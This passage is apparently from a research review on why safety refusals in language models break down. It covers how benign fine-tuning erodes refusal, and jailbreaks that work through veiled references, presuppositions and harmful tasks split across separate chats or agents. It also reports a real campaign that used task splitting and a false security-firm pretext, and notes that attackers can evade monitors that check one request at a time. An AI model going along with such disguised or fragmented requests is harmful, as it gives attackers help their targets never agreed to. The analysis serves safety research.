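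Cao and colleagues did not test whether the change before the answer causes the loss of refusal. The timing fits a causal role. After 200 training examples, median retention at the template's last token had already fallen to 0.50, close to its final 0.45, while compliance had risen by less than half of its eventual increase. But the probe at this token may largely measure the model's tendency to refuse, in which case a correlation with refusal would be unsurprising. In the original models, it flagged 47% to 83% of a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, which chat models often refuse. The probe at the request's last token flagged 1% to 6% of the same set.

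### Drift of the refusal direction

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) used another method to measure the change before the answer. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models for ten passes through a mixture of reasoning problems and general dialogue. At several points, they recomputed the refusal direction in each layer and measured its cosine similarity to the original direction.

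The direction turned in all three models, most sharply during the first pass through the data. In the two Llama models, the drift tended to increase with depth. In Qwen2, it was strongest in the middle layers but also strong in the deep layers.

A frozen probe's score falls if the refusal direction turns or if the gap between the groups shrinks. In the toy pancake model, the refusal direction was (4, 3), which has length 5. Suppose that after fine-tuning, the difference between the averages is (0, 5). The gap is still 5, but the new direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the old one, so the frozen probe measures only 60% of the gap. If the difference is (0, 4) instead, a new probe measures 80% of the original gap and the frozen one measures 48%. Cao and colleagues' results look like the second case, since refitting the probe recovered only some of the separation.

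Du and colleagues also tested the role of drift more directly, by penalising changes in how far the model's states extended along the original refusal direction. With the penalty, the direction drifted less and the model stayed safer, which supports their view that drift contributes to the loss of refusal. But the penalty also restricts training in general, and at high strength it reduced what the model learned from the new task, so some of the benefit could come from changing the model less.

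### The first few tokens of the answer

The template's last token matters because the model chooses the start of its answer there. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training changes little beyond that start. (The paper shares its first author with the 2023 experiments on Alpaca and Dolly.) The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product,

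P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(rest of h | x, h₁),

where h₁ is its first token. Training can make the whole product small by reducing only the first factor. Suppose the pancake model starts a recipe with probability 0.01, and once it has started, it continues with probability 0.9. It gives the recipe 0.9% of the time. If training on other subjects raises the first factor to 0.5, the rate becomes 45%, although the second factor has not changed.

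Qi and colleagues found several signs that real models work this way. They compared the next-token probabilities of Llama 2 and Gemma chat models with those of their base models, at each position in a set of harmful answers. The difference was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. Attacks on Llama 2 7B succeeded 42.1% of the time when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when they supplied the first 40. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

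They suggest that this shallowness comes from the training data. Human writers don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse, so the supervised fine-tuning data contains no such examples. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening for the reward model to penalise.

Benign fine-tuning may weaken refusal by changing how the model begins its answers. Chat models learn to open with fixed phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while many datasets go straight to the answer. The model therefore gives low probability to the first tokens of the training answers, and these tokens produce the largest gradients. Qi and colleagues measured this pattern in Llama 2 on a dataset of dialogue summaries and one of database queries. They propose that the large updates to these openings also disturb the openings of refusals. The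 timing is consistent with this, as attack success rose from 1.5% to 22.1% within ten training steps on the summaries and reached only 25.5% after more than 600 steps.

To test the account, they penalised changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens. They also used a warm-up, in which the learning rate starts low and rises over the first ten steps. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 2 in per cent.

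| Training | Summaries | Database queries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.4 | 15.4 |
| Ordinary, with warm-up | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| First tokens constrained | 23.1 | 2.0 |
| First tokens constrained, with warm-up | 3.2 | 3.2 |

For these datasets, the warm-up alone worked almost as well as the warm-up and the constraint together. On the summaries, the constraint without a warm-up did almost nothing. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the first tokens in particular need protecting during benign fine-tuning, and it fits Kim and colleagues' argument about large early updates at least as well. The constraint had a much clearer effect on openly harmful data, where attack success was 89.4% with the warm-up alone and 4.6% with both. A warm-up does not always preserve refusal, since many of Cao and colleagues' LoRA models lost it even though their training began with a shorter warm-up of about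 six steps.

An experiment by Qi and colleagues supports the account better. They trained Llama 2 to return to a refusal after the beginning of a harmful answer. After ordinary fine-tuning on the summaries, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time, compared with 23.4% without that training. The model had also received extra safety training, so depth may not be the only reason for the drop. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) shows that shallowness depends on the training method. Staged preference training suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer almost three times as strongly as standard DPO.

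Refusal behavior is a few tokens deep, but the model's recognition of harm may extend further into an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes taking the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn and inserting them partway through an answer. The further a harmful answer had gone, the more clearly the model's internal states at those tokens showed that the answer was harmful. A model can also lose refusal while its answers still begin with one, as Kazdan and colleagues showed using training examples that refuse and then answer. The opening of the answer is probably the most easily disrupted part of refusal, but other parts can fail too.

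### Curvature and the weights

The curvature explanation starts from how much a small change in the weights, Δθ, alters the model's responses to harmful requests. For a model that refuses as intended, the change in its output probabilities is approximately

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix. Researchers often estimate F from the gradients gᵢ of the log-probability of N example refusals:

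F̂ = (1/N) Σ gᵢ gᵢᵀ.

Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of this empirical Fisher matrix, F̂, and measures the curvature in the most sensitive direction. Suppose a pancake model with two weights has gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1) for two refusals. F̂ then has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the sharpness is 9. Changing the first weight by 0.1 alters the refusals by about ½ × 9 × 0.01 = 0.045, and changing the second by the same amount alters them by about 0.005.

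#### Drifting into a sensitive direction

If refusal depends on a few sensitive directions among billions of weights, an unrelated task should rarely touch them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, try to explain why refusal weakens anyway. In an idealised version of training with infinitely small steps, the weights after time t are approximately

θ(t) ≈ θ(0) − t g + (t²/2)(∇g)g,

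where g is the gradient of the new task's loss and ∇g describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. At first, g may have almost no component in the sensitive directions. But as the weights move, the gradient can turn towards them, through the last term.

The proof requires refusal to depend on a few directions with high curvature, the first gradient to nearly avoid them, and later gradients to turn towards them. Under these conditions, movement in these directions grows with t², where t is training time. The damage grows with the square of that movement, or t⁴, so doubling the training time early on multiplies the damage by 16.

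Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety inevitable under these conditions, but they did not show that real fine-tuning meets all of them. They confirmed in two small models that a few directions account for most of the curvature. They did not measure how strongly the gradient turns towards those directions, because this required too much computation. The observed timing does not clearly support the t⁴ law either, since most of the damage in Llama 2 occurred within ten steps, after which it levelled off. The law could still hold for an even earlier period, and it describes probabilities, not compliance rates.

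They did test whether movement in the sensitive directions goes with harm, using an overlap score,

Δθᵀ F Δθ,

computed on a compressed version of the weights. After full training, the score was generally higher for harmful data and for bad medical or financial advice than for ordinary datasets. (Bad advice is not benign in the sense used here.) After LoRA training there was no clear relation. Even with full training, the score missed an important case. In Qwen3-1.7B, 100 maths problems raised average harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42 on a 5-point scale, close to the 3.86 for bad medical advice, although Springer and colleagues report much lower overlap for the ordinary datasets. The score also describes only where the weights end up, so it can't show whether they got there by the proposed route.

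#### Sharpness in the last layers

Guo and colleagues measured curvature before and after fine-tuning, mainly in the matrix that writes each MLP's output to the residual stream. They used the copy of Llama-3.1-8B that had received extra training on about 10,000 refusals, which had reduced sharpness for refusals by a factor of roughly 100 in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness fell further in the middle layers but rose in the last ones, by a factor of 11.2 in the final layer.

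For comparison, the researchers took a copy of the model trained to answer science questions and fine-tuned it on the same number of Alpaca examples. Sharpness for the science answers rose by a factor of only 1.2 in the final layer. They conclude that benign fine-tuning disrupts the late step that turns recognition of harm into refusal, and affects the model's knowledge much less. Accuracy on the science questions still fell from 90.9% to 77.4%.

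The 11.2-fold rise in measured sharpness may be a result of weaker refusal as well as a cause. The empirical matrix uses the gradients of fixed refusals. When a model already gives those refusals a probability close to 1, the gradients are small, and so is the measured sharpness. Guo and colleagues took their test examples from the same data used to train this copy to refuse, which would explain part of the hundredfold reduction. Once fine-tuning makes the refusals less likely, the gradients grow again, and so does the measured sharpness.

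Springer and colleagues describe safety as lying in sharply curved directions, while Guo and colleagues found that safety training flattened the curvature. Both could be right, because the first claim is about how concentrated the curvature is and the second is about its absolute size. Guo and colleagues also found strong concentration. In the model before its extra training, the most sharply curved direction in each matrix accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science answers.

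### Restoring refusal

Activation patching, which here means copying an internal state from one version of a model into another, is a more direct test of a broken link. Guo and colleagues copied the state from which the model predicts the first token of its answer, one layer at a time. They scored each output by a margin m, the score of the likeliest refusal token minus that of the likeliest compliance token, and computed

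effect = (m with the copied state − m without it) / (m of the source model − m without it).

Copying the final-layer state from the model that still refused into the fine-tuned model had an effect of 0.969, where 1 means the copied state transfers the whole difference between the two versions. Copying in the opposite direction turned the refusing model's margin negative, so it favoured compliance.

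Replacing the final-layer state is almost guaranteed to give an effect near 1, wherever the change began. That state already includes the effects of the earlier layers, and it goes through only one more normalisation and one matrix before it becomes the scores for the first token. The result is therefore weak evidence for Guo and colleagues' claim that the final layer controls the switch from refusal to compliance.

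They also read next-token scores from each layer, much as Weng and colleagues did. After fine-tuning, the scores for refusal tokens still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for compliance tokens rose earlier and ended higher. This supports the idea that the refusal signal remains but a stronger push towards answering outweighs it.

Refusal was also easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, training on ten safety examples reduced attack success to 0% in both Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. This quick recovery suggests that the models did not have to relearn what is harmful. The recovered models did about as well as before on most general benchmarks, but those benchmarks do not measure whether the models had started refusing harmless requests.

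Starting every answer with a fixed refusal phrase also helped, without any retraining. It reduced attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in the copy of Llama-3.1 with 256 extra refusal examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the copy with about 10,000. Guo and colleagues argue that the phrase adds no knowledge, so the model must still have had what it needed to refuse. However, the base version of Llama 2, which never had safety training, responded the same way. A refusal phrase may simply make further refusal the most likely continuation, so this kind of recovery is weaker evidence that anything from safety training survived.

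### Late layers or middle layers

Guo and colleagues place the change in the last layers, but Cao and colleagues found that it began earlier in the network. At the template's last token, the difference between models that lost refusal and models that kept it first appeared between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers. In five of the eight models, the difference was visible by the halfway point, although it was largest in the last third.

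Cao and colleagues measured the states, which carry forward any change from earlier layers, while Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive refusals were to each layer's weights. Refusals can become more sensitive to a layer's weights even if the weakening starts elsewhere. Guo and colleagues also patched the state at only one token, so later layers could still draw on altered states at all the other tokens. This would make a repair in the middle of the network look less effective than it might be.

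The training methods differed too. Cao and colleagues' LoRA runs changed only the attention weights, and refusal still weakened in many of those models. Refusal can therefore fail without a change to the late MLP weights, though the late MLPs may still be where an earlier change has its largest effect. Probes on the outputs of individual layer parts are consistent with this, since the largest loss of separation was in the MLP outputs at the template's last token.

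Lee and colleagues did a more demanding patching experiment on models trained on harmful examples. They replaced the whole state at one layer with the original model's, for the prompt and every generated token, and counted actual refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the damage had occurred by the middle of the network, since replacing the state at layer 15 of 32 was enough to bring back at least half of the refusals that patching could restore. The layers above had also changed in training, but they could still produce a refusal when they received the original state.

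They then repeated the training with the first 18 layers frozen. The model still lost refusal, but patching now restored it only from layers 27 and 28 onwards, so training had produced the same behaviour by changing later layers. If the depth at which benign fine-tuning weakens refusal also depends on which weights it can change, Guo and colleagues and Cao and colleagues may be describing different faults.

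## Requests that refer to harmful content without naming it

When a request doesn't name the harmful content, the missing part may come from an earlier message, from general knowledge and social norms, or from the answers to several separate requests.

Suppose a film studio tells an assistant not to reveal the ending of a new thriller, in which the detective dies in a lighthouse. If a user asks how the film ends, the assistant declines. The user might instead chat about the film's locations, including the lighthouse, and later ask what happens to the detective there. That question looks ordinary by itself, so the assistant has to connect it with the earlier messages to see that an answer would reveal the ending.

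Another user might ask whether the detective could return in a sequel. No earlier message makes this question sensitive. The assistant will notice that an honest answer would give away the ending only if it already knows that dead characters rarely return.

A more patient user might ask in separate chats who goes to the lighthouse, who comes back, and who takes over the detective's office. Each answer reveals little, but together they reveal the ending. This kind of split request is an implicit reference only in a loose sense, because none of the questions refers to the ending and the user combines the answers.

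An attack may combine these approaches, and some attacks fit none of them. For example, *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) describes test sets in which the text is harmless and the harmful meaning is only in an attached image.

### References to earlier messages

*CoSafe* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) was an early systematic test of harmful requests that refer to earlier messages. The researchers used GPT-4 to expand each of 1,400 harmful requests, 100 from each of 14 categories, into a short dialogue whose last question referred back to the harmful subject without naming it. The table shows the percentage of answers that a classifier labelled harmful for five open models, all with 6 to 8 billion parameters.

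| Model | Single plain request | Dialogue with a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 34.7 | 53.5 |
| Llama 2 | 14.5 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3 | 34.9 | 11.0 |
| ChatGLM3 | 7.4 | 13.5 |
| Mistral | 16.6 | 15.3 |

Replacing the name of harmful content with a reference to it doesn't reliably stop a model from refusing. The dialogues made three models less safe and Llama 3 much safer, while Mistral hardly changed. Llama 3 refused more often in the dialogues, and Yu and colleagues suggest that the extra context sometimes helps a model avoid an unsafe answer. They also found that 3 of the 50 dialogues they inspected had drifted away from the original request, which is too few to explain Llama 3's improvement.

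Later that year, *You Know What I'm Saying* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2024) tested a much stronger version on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The method separates the subject of a request from what the user wants to know about it. One harmless-looking task introduces the subject, another refers back to it, and a follow-up message asks for more detail. GPT-4o rewrote each request, and if one version failed, the researchers tried another, up to 20 times. The next table shows percentage success rates against four leading models of the time.

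| Model | Plain request | First attempt | Within 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 1 | 42 | 88 |
| Qwen-2-72B | 0 | 49 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 58 | 95 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 59 | 94 |
| Average | 0.25 | 52 | 91.75 |

The first-attempt rate is the fairer comparison with plain requests, and it is already high. Rewriting requests in the past tense, which still names the harmful content, succeeded 27.25% of the time on the first attempt and 61% of the time within 20 attempts.

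About 8% of the requests never succeeded. Far fewer would have failed every time if each attempt had the same 52% chance of success, so some requests are much harder to disguise than others. Most of the models were best at resisting requests for sexual content, and three of them also resisted requests involving physical harm fairly well. Wu and colleagues think that many such requests do not split into two harmless parts.

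These figures come from a Llama judge that had agreed with human judges 90.7% of the time. The average success rate fell under stricter rules but remained high. It was 88.25% when only GPT-4's top score for maliciousness counted as success, and 81.25% when answers containing a refusal phrase were also excluded.

### Meaning that comes from background knowledge

Puzzler, an attack from *Play Guessing Game with LLM* (2024), gives a model clues to a harmful request without ever stating it. The model has to infer the request from the clues and what it knows about the subject. Puzzler's success rate was 14.0 to 82.7 percentage points higher than those of the attacks used for comparison.

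In *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid*, Chen, Zi and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models on meaning that depends on social norms. They drew on two ideas from linguistics, presupposition and implicature. A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "When did the detective's widow move away?" presupposes that the detective has died. An implicature is something a speaker suggests without stating it. If someone asks whether the detective will be in the sequel and the director replies, "We've hired a new lead," the implicature is that he won't.

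The attacker gives the model a text that implies a prejudice but contains no openly hostile words, then has it spell out the unstated assumption and draw further conclusions from it. In one version the researchers asked about presuppositions, and in the other about implicatures. They tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B on three kinds of social harm. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the four models.

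| Kind of harm | Direct request | Presupposition | Implicature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes (BBQ) | 53.7 | 93.9 | 97.6 |
| Implicit hate speech | 6.7 | 79.7 | 78.1 |
| Discriminatory code (PolyGuard) | 9.5 | 59.6 | 24.8 |
| Average | 23.3 | 77.7 | 66.8 |

The direct request used the same text but asked for the harmful output straight away. On BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, direct requests succeeded 15.2% of the time on Qwen and 86.0% on Gemini. Because some models hardly refused these requests, the BBQ results are weak evidence about how to get around refusal. Without BBQ, the gap is even larger, with success rates of 8.1% for direct requests and 69.6% for the presupposition version.

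The attack may benefit from taking more turns than a direct request, but there is some evidence that the inferred assumption matters more. Two older multi-turn attacks, ActorAttack and Crescendo, averaged only 23.3% and 17.6%. This evidence would be stronger if the older attacks had worked as intended. In examples that Chen and colleagues print, ActorAttack either used openly negative wording or switched to an unrelated subject such as school sports.

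Extra reasoning weakened the presupposition attack only a little. When the researchers raised Claude Opus 5.5's reasoning from none to the maximum, the attack's success rate fell from 95.1% to 80.0% on BBQ, from 88.0% to 82.2% on hate speech and from 70.4% to 65.0% on code. The success rate of direct requests on BBQ fell proportionally much more, from 55.4% to 28.9%.

The results show less clearly how harmful the answers were. The judge, a DeepSeek model, only checked whether an answer contained stereotypical, hateful or discriminatory content, so an answer that describes the prejudice behind someone else's remark may count the same as one that endorses it. Three people also checked 100 cases for whether the inference was relevant, whether it concerned the right social group, and whether the resulting stereotypes differed from one another. All three approved 90% of the presupposition cases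 and 82% of the implicature cases on every criterion, but no criterion covered whether the model endorsed the stereotypes.

Chen and colleagues also left out requests for dangerous technical help. They chose social harms because these depend on unstated norms, whereas technical requests usually contain explicit signs of harm. The study's 77.7% success rate therefore doesn't show how often the same models would explain how to make a weapon.

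This attack also relies partly on earlier messages. The harmful content first comes from background knowledge, but once the model has stated the assumption, the next question can refer back to that statement.

### Harm split across several requests

In these tests, a single conversation contained enough information for the model to identify what the user wanted. That may not be true when a user splits a task across separate conversations.

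*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that a user can split a harmful task between different models. Many harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. A user could ask a capable, careful assistant for a polished summary of a thriller up to the last act, then have a less careful assistant add the harmful ending.

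The researchers applied this idea to writing programs with deliberate security flaws. Claude 3 Opus never produced such a program in their tests, and Llama 2 70B did so at most 3.3% of the time, even when it first wrote a secure program and then added the flaw. When Opus wrote the secure program and Llama added the flaw, the success rate was 42.7%. The gain was smaller when the weaker model was already fairly capable and willing. Mistral 7B succeeded 24.3% of the time alone and 49.7% with help from Opus. GPT-4 judged whether the programs worked and had the flaw, so the exact rates are uncertain.

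Opus's refusal training should not have stopped it from helping, because asking for a secure program is legitimate. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model could contribute to misuse in this way.

#### Splitting tasks for agents

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduced DecompBench to measure the problem in agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. It has 253 harmful office and computing tasks in eight categories, such as data theft, financial crime and tampering with records. Kothamasu and colleagues wrote 101 task outlines by hand, each as a graph of interdependent steps, and generated the tasks from those. Older benchmarks instead split existing harmful tasks into pieces, which were often suspicious or unnatural.

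GPT-4o then divided each task into 3 to 9 instructions, with an average of 6. The researchers cleared the agent's conversation history after every instruction, as though each came from a new account. Only the agent's changes to files, databases and other services carried over. Some instructions referred to files from earlier steps, so these tasks also refer to content found elsewhere.

Three safety classifiers, each checking instructions one at a time, labelled 96.5% to 97.3% of them harmless. An attack counted as successful only if the agent achieved every required result, and as refused if the agent declined any instruction. The table shows the success and refusal rates, in per cent, for the whole task in one request and for the task split into separate instructions.

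| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Succeeded, whole | Succeeded, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0 | 68.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0 | 42.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

Splitting a task makes the harm less visible and the work easier. The results for Qwen3-Coder-30B suggest that both effects matter. It refused less than a quarter of the whole tasks but completed only 15.7% of them, so most of its failures were not refusals. The researchers also gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model with its refusals removed, which refused none of them but also completed none. For the other agents, the large fall in refusals is clearer evidence that splitting defeats safety training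 than any rise in success, which could partly come from simpler instructions.

Among split tasks that did not fully succeed, between 2.8% and 32.1% involved a refusal, depending on the agent. In the rest, the agent attempted the task but made a mistake, such as sending a badly formed command to a database.

#### A real case, and the limits of checking single requests

Attackers have already used this approach. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, that used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. The attackers split the work into small tasks that looked innocent and withheld the overall purpose. They also told the model that it was working for a legitimate security firm, so the case doesn't show how well splitting the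 work would have succeeded on its own.

By September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that this campaign's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. This finding covers automated attacks in general, so it doesn't show how common task splitting has become.

If ordinary users send the same requests as the attacker, a monitor that checks one request at a time cannot detect the attack. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) explains that a monitor that correctly grouped all of one attacker's requests could still block the attack, but an attacker can prevent this grouping by using new accounts. If ordinary users also use new accounts that look the same, stronger protection necessarily blocks more of their harmless requests.

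### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

Wu and colleagues compared models within three families and reported that larger models were more vulnerable to their attack, which they attributed to larger models being better at using context. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced an answer to which GPT-4 gave its top maliciousness score, and the percentage that produced an answer without a refusal phrase.

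| Model | Harmful answer | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-0.5B | 35 | 87 |
| Qwen-2-1.5B | 67 | 92 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 80 | 93 |
| Qwen-2-72B | 81 | 87 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77 | 81 |
| Llama-3-70B | 84 | 88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87 | 92 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 92 |

The attack's success rate in the Qwen family rose from 35% to 81%, but refusals hardly changed. If both columns describe the same answers, the smallest model gave at least 52 answers out of 100 that neither refused nor contained the harmful content. It seems to have failed at the task rather than detected the harm, which is also what Wu and colleagues say about this model. Nearly all of the rise came between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a tenfold increase in size after that added one percentage point. The differences in the Llama and GPT families, 7 and 8 requests out of 100, could be due to chance.

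Other researchers have also seen small models appear safe because they did not understand an attack. *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (2025) reports that TinyLlama was the most vulnerable of the tested models to plain harmful requests, yet strongly resisted an attack that hides words in pictures made of typed characters. It did not understand the pictures and often replied with meaningless phrases, which the judge counted as harmless.

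A fairer test would also give each model a harmless task with the same structure, such as a disguised question about the ending of a well-known film. Researchers could then measure how often each model fails to understand the reference, and compare refusals only among models that understand it.

Evidence from other jailbreaks is mixed on whether larger or more capable models resist attacks better. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found no clear relation between model size and average attack success. Models with better general knowledge refused undisguised harmful requests more often, but they also complied more often with one attack that disguised the request in meaningful text. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) tested over 600 pairings of attacking and target models and found that more capable attackers succeeded more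 often. It forecast that a human attacker of fixed skill would succeed less often as target models improved. These pairings covered automated jailbreaking in general, so requests that refer to harmful content without naming it might follow a different pattern.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how useful models' answers to split requests were, separately from whether the models refused. The same model split each of 600 harmful goals into five neutral questions and later combined the answers, and only the model answering the questions varied. Four other models compared the combined results in pairs and chose the one in each pair that gave more practical help towards the harmful goal.

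Larger Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tended to beat smaller ones from the same family, although they refused more. Gemma 3 1B fully or partly refused 5.4% of the questions, compared with 14.1% for the 27B version. The rates for Qwen3 were 1.4% at 0.6 billion parameters and 5.3% at 32 billion. The larger models' better answers evidently outweighed their additional refusals. GPT-5.2 did well in the comparisons despite partly refusing 19.2% of the questions, so a partial refusal can still contain useful material.

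Liao and colleagues also give a mathematical account of the effect of scale. Let R* be the probability that answers drawn from an ideal model of the training data would combine into something forbidden, and let R be the same probability for the real model. If the attacker asks k questions, then

|R − R*| ≤ √(½ Σ Δᵢ),

where Δᵢ measures how far the real model's answers to question i depart from the ideal ones. Suppose perfect answers to five questions about the thriller would reveal the ending 60% of the time, and each Δᵢ is 0.02. The right-hand side is about 0.22, so the real assistant's answers would reveal the ending at least 38% of the time. As a model improves, its risk has to lie closer to that of the training data.

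The bound is less informative about real models than this example suggests. Δᵢ covers a whole answer, so small differences at each token add up. If the difference is only 0.01 per token over a 200-token answer, Δᵢ is 2, and the bound for five questions is about 2.2. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so a bound of 2.2 rules nothing out. The bound also doesn't imply that risk rises with model size, because a weaker model's risk could be above or below R*.

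To test the idea, Liao and colleagues broke 100 how-to instructions into separate facts, added the facts to a training text and withheld the instructions. Wider models assigned the withheld instructions higher probabilities than narrower ones did. The gap in probability between these instructions and a control set of 100 others also grew with width. But the training text contained the facts for the control set too, so the gap may reflect only a difference between the two sets of instructions. Leaving out the facts for one set would have been a better control.

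DecompBench shows the opposite trend in some of the newest models. Splitting worked less well on GPT-5.6 Sol than on GPT-5-mini, and less well on Claude Opus 5 than on Claude Haiku 4.5. The OpenAI models differed by 20 points, 11 from refusals and 9 from mistakes. The Anthropic models differed by 25 points, 8 from refusals and 17 from mistakes. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the mistakes to overthinking. They ran the two stronger models only once, but repeated runs of the two smaller ones varied by about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain these differences.

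## Why implicit requests are not refused

When a model answers a veiled request that it would refuse if the request were stated plainly, it probably either fails to detect the harm or detects it and still does not refuse. For example, if a user asks the film assistant what happens to the detective "there", the assistant might work out that "there" means the lighthouse but not connect the answer to the ending it has to keep secret. Or it might make the connection and reveal the ending anyway.

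Success rates look the same under both explanations, so distinguishing them requires measuring the model's internal states. The two token positions that Cao and colleagues used for fine-tuned models would also work here, with one unchanged model and two versions of each request. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Request | Harmfulness at the request's last token | Refusal at the template's last token |
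|---|---|---|
| Plain and refused | high | high |
| Veiled, harm not registered | low | low |
| Veiled, harm registered but not refused | high | low |

Suppose a harmfulness probe scores plain questions about the ending 1 and questions about the soundtrack 0. If the veiled question scored 0.9, that would support the second explanation, as long as similar questions with harmless answers, such as what the detective eats there, scored close to 0.

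A score of 0.1 would be harder to interpret, because probes partly detect wording. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A probe that relies on wording might also miss a veiled request that lacks the usual words, even if the model represents the harm in some other form.

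Neither explanation is needed when a task is split across separate chats, because each request may be harmless by itself, leaving the model nothing to detect.

### What other jailbreaks do inside a model

Researchers have made similar measurements for several other jailbreaks, with mixed results. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts generally suppressed the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of them. A classifier based only on the harmfulness signal classified 75% of the persuasive prompts that had jailbroken a Qwen2 model as harmful, compared with 17.8% for the content filter Llama Guard 3. Most of those prompts therefore seem to fit the second explanation.

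In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) found more support for the first explanation. They collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, and studied seven chat models from 2023 and 2024. They derived a harmfulness direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless rewrites that kept most of the wording. In most of the models, requests with a successful jailbreak scored lower along this direction, measured at the end of the request, than the same requests without a jailbreak.

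However, the size of the drop did not predict success. Asking for the answer as a poem caused one of the largest drops but worked on only 33% of requests in Vicuna 13B. A role-play that worked on 96% of requests in Qwen1.5 14B caused a smaller drop.

Ball and colleagues also tested whether the drop in the harmfulness signal helped the jailbreaks work. For each type of jailbreak, they computed the average change it made to the model's internal state. They then subtracted that change while the model processed other jailbreaks that had worked before. In Vicuna 13B, only about 2% of those jailbreaks still succeeded. When they removed the harmfulness component from the change before subtracting it, 48% succeeded, compared with 66% when they subtracted a random change of the same size. This suggests that lowering the harmfulness signal was a large part of how these jailbreaks worked in Vicuna.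 In MPT 7B, removing that component made almost no difference (5% and 7%).

The conflict with Zhao and colleagues may come partly from where each group measured. Ball and colleagues knew that the tokens that close an instruction are closely related to refusal, so they repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over the whole request. The drops were then smaller in every model except MPT, so some of the original drop may have been a loss of the refusal signal.

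Each explanation may be right for different attacks. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B under three attacks. Giving the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, while hiding the request in code suppressed both. Rewriting the request suppressed the harmfulness signal but, oddly, activated the refusal signal. The model still answered the rewritten requests, so a strong refusal signal just before the answer does not guarantee a refusal.

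Of the three attacks, rewriting is the most like an implicit reference, so it provides weak evidence that the model also fails to register the harm in veiled requests. But the model may register the harm later. The harmfulness signal returned over the first 32 tokens of the answer, strongly for the persona and rewriting attacks and more weakly for code. By then the model has already begun to comply, and Qi and colleagues' work on shallow safety training suggests that it is unlikely to switch to refusing.

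### The closest measurement of implicit references

None of these studies measured an implicit reference at the end of the request. The closest work is *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025), which examines Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and builds on the model's own replies. In one of the paper's conversations, the final question refers to a weapon only by a pronoun.

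Researchers tested Llama-3-8B and a version with circuit breakers, which is extra training that disrupts the internal states associated with harmful text. For each of five conversations, they kept the final harmful answer fixed and varied how many of the earlier messages they gave the model. A probe labelled each token of that answer as harmful or benign. The more of the conversation they included, the fewer tokens the probe labelled harmful, and the number usually fell sharply as soon as they included one earlier exchange. When they replaced the conversation with a plain harmful request, the probe's classification of the same answer shifted towards harmful.

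The context therefore changed how the model represented identical text, which fits the first explanation. It made almost no difference whether the earlier replies appeared as the model's own or as part of one long user message.

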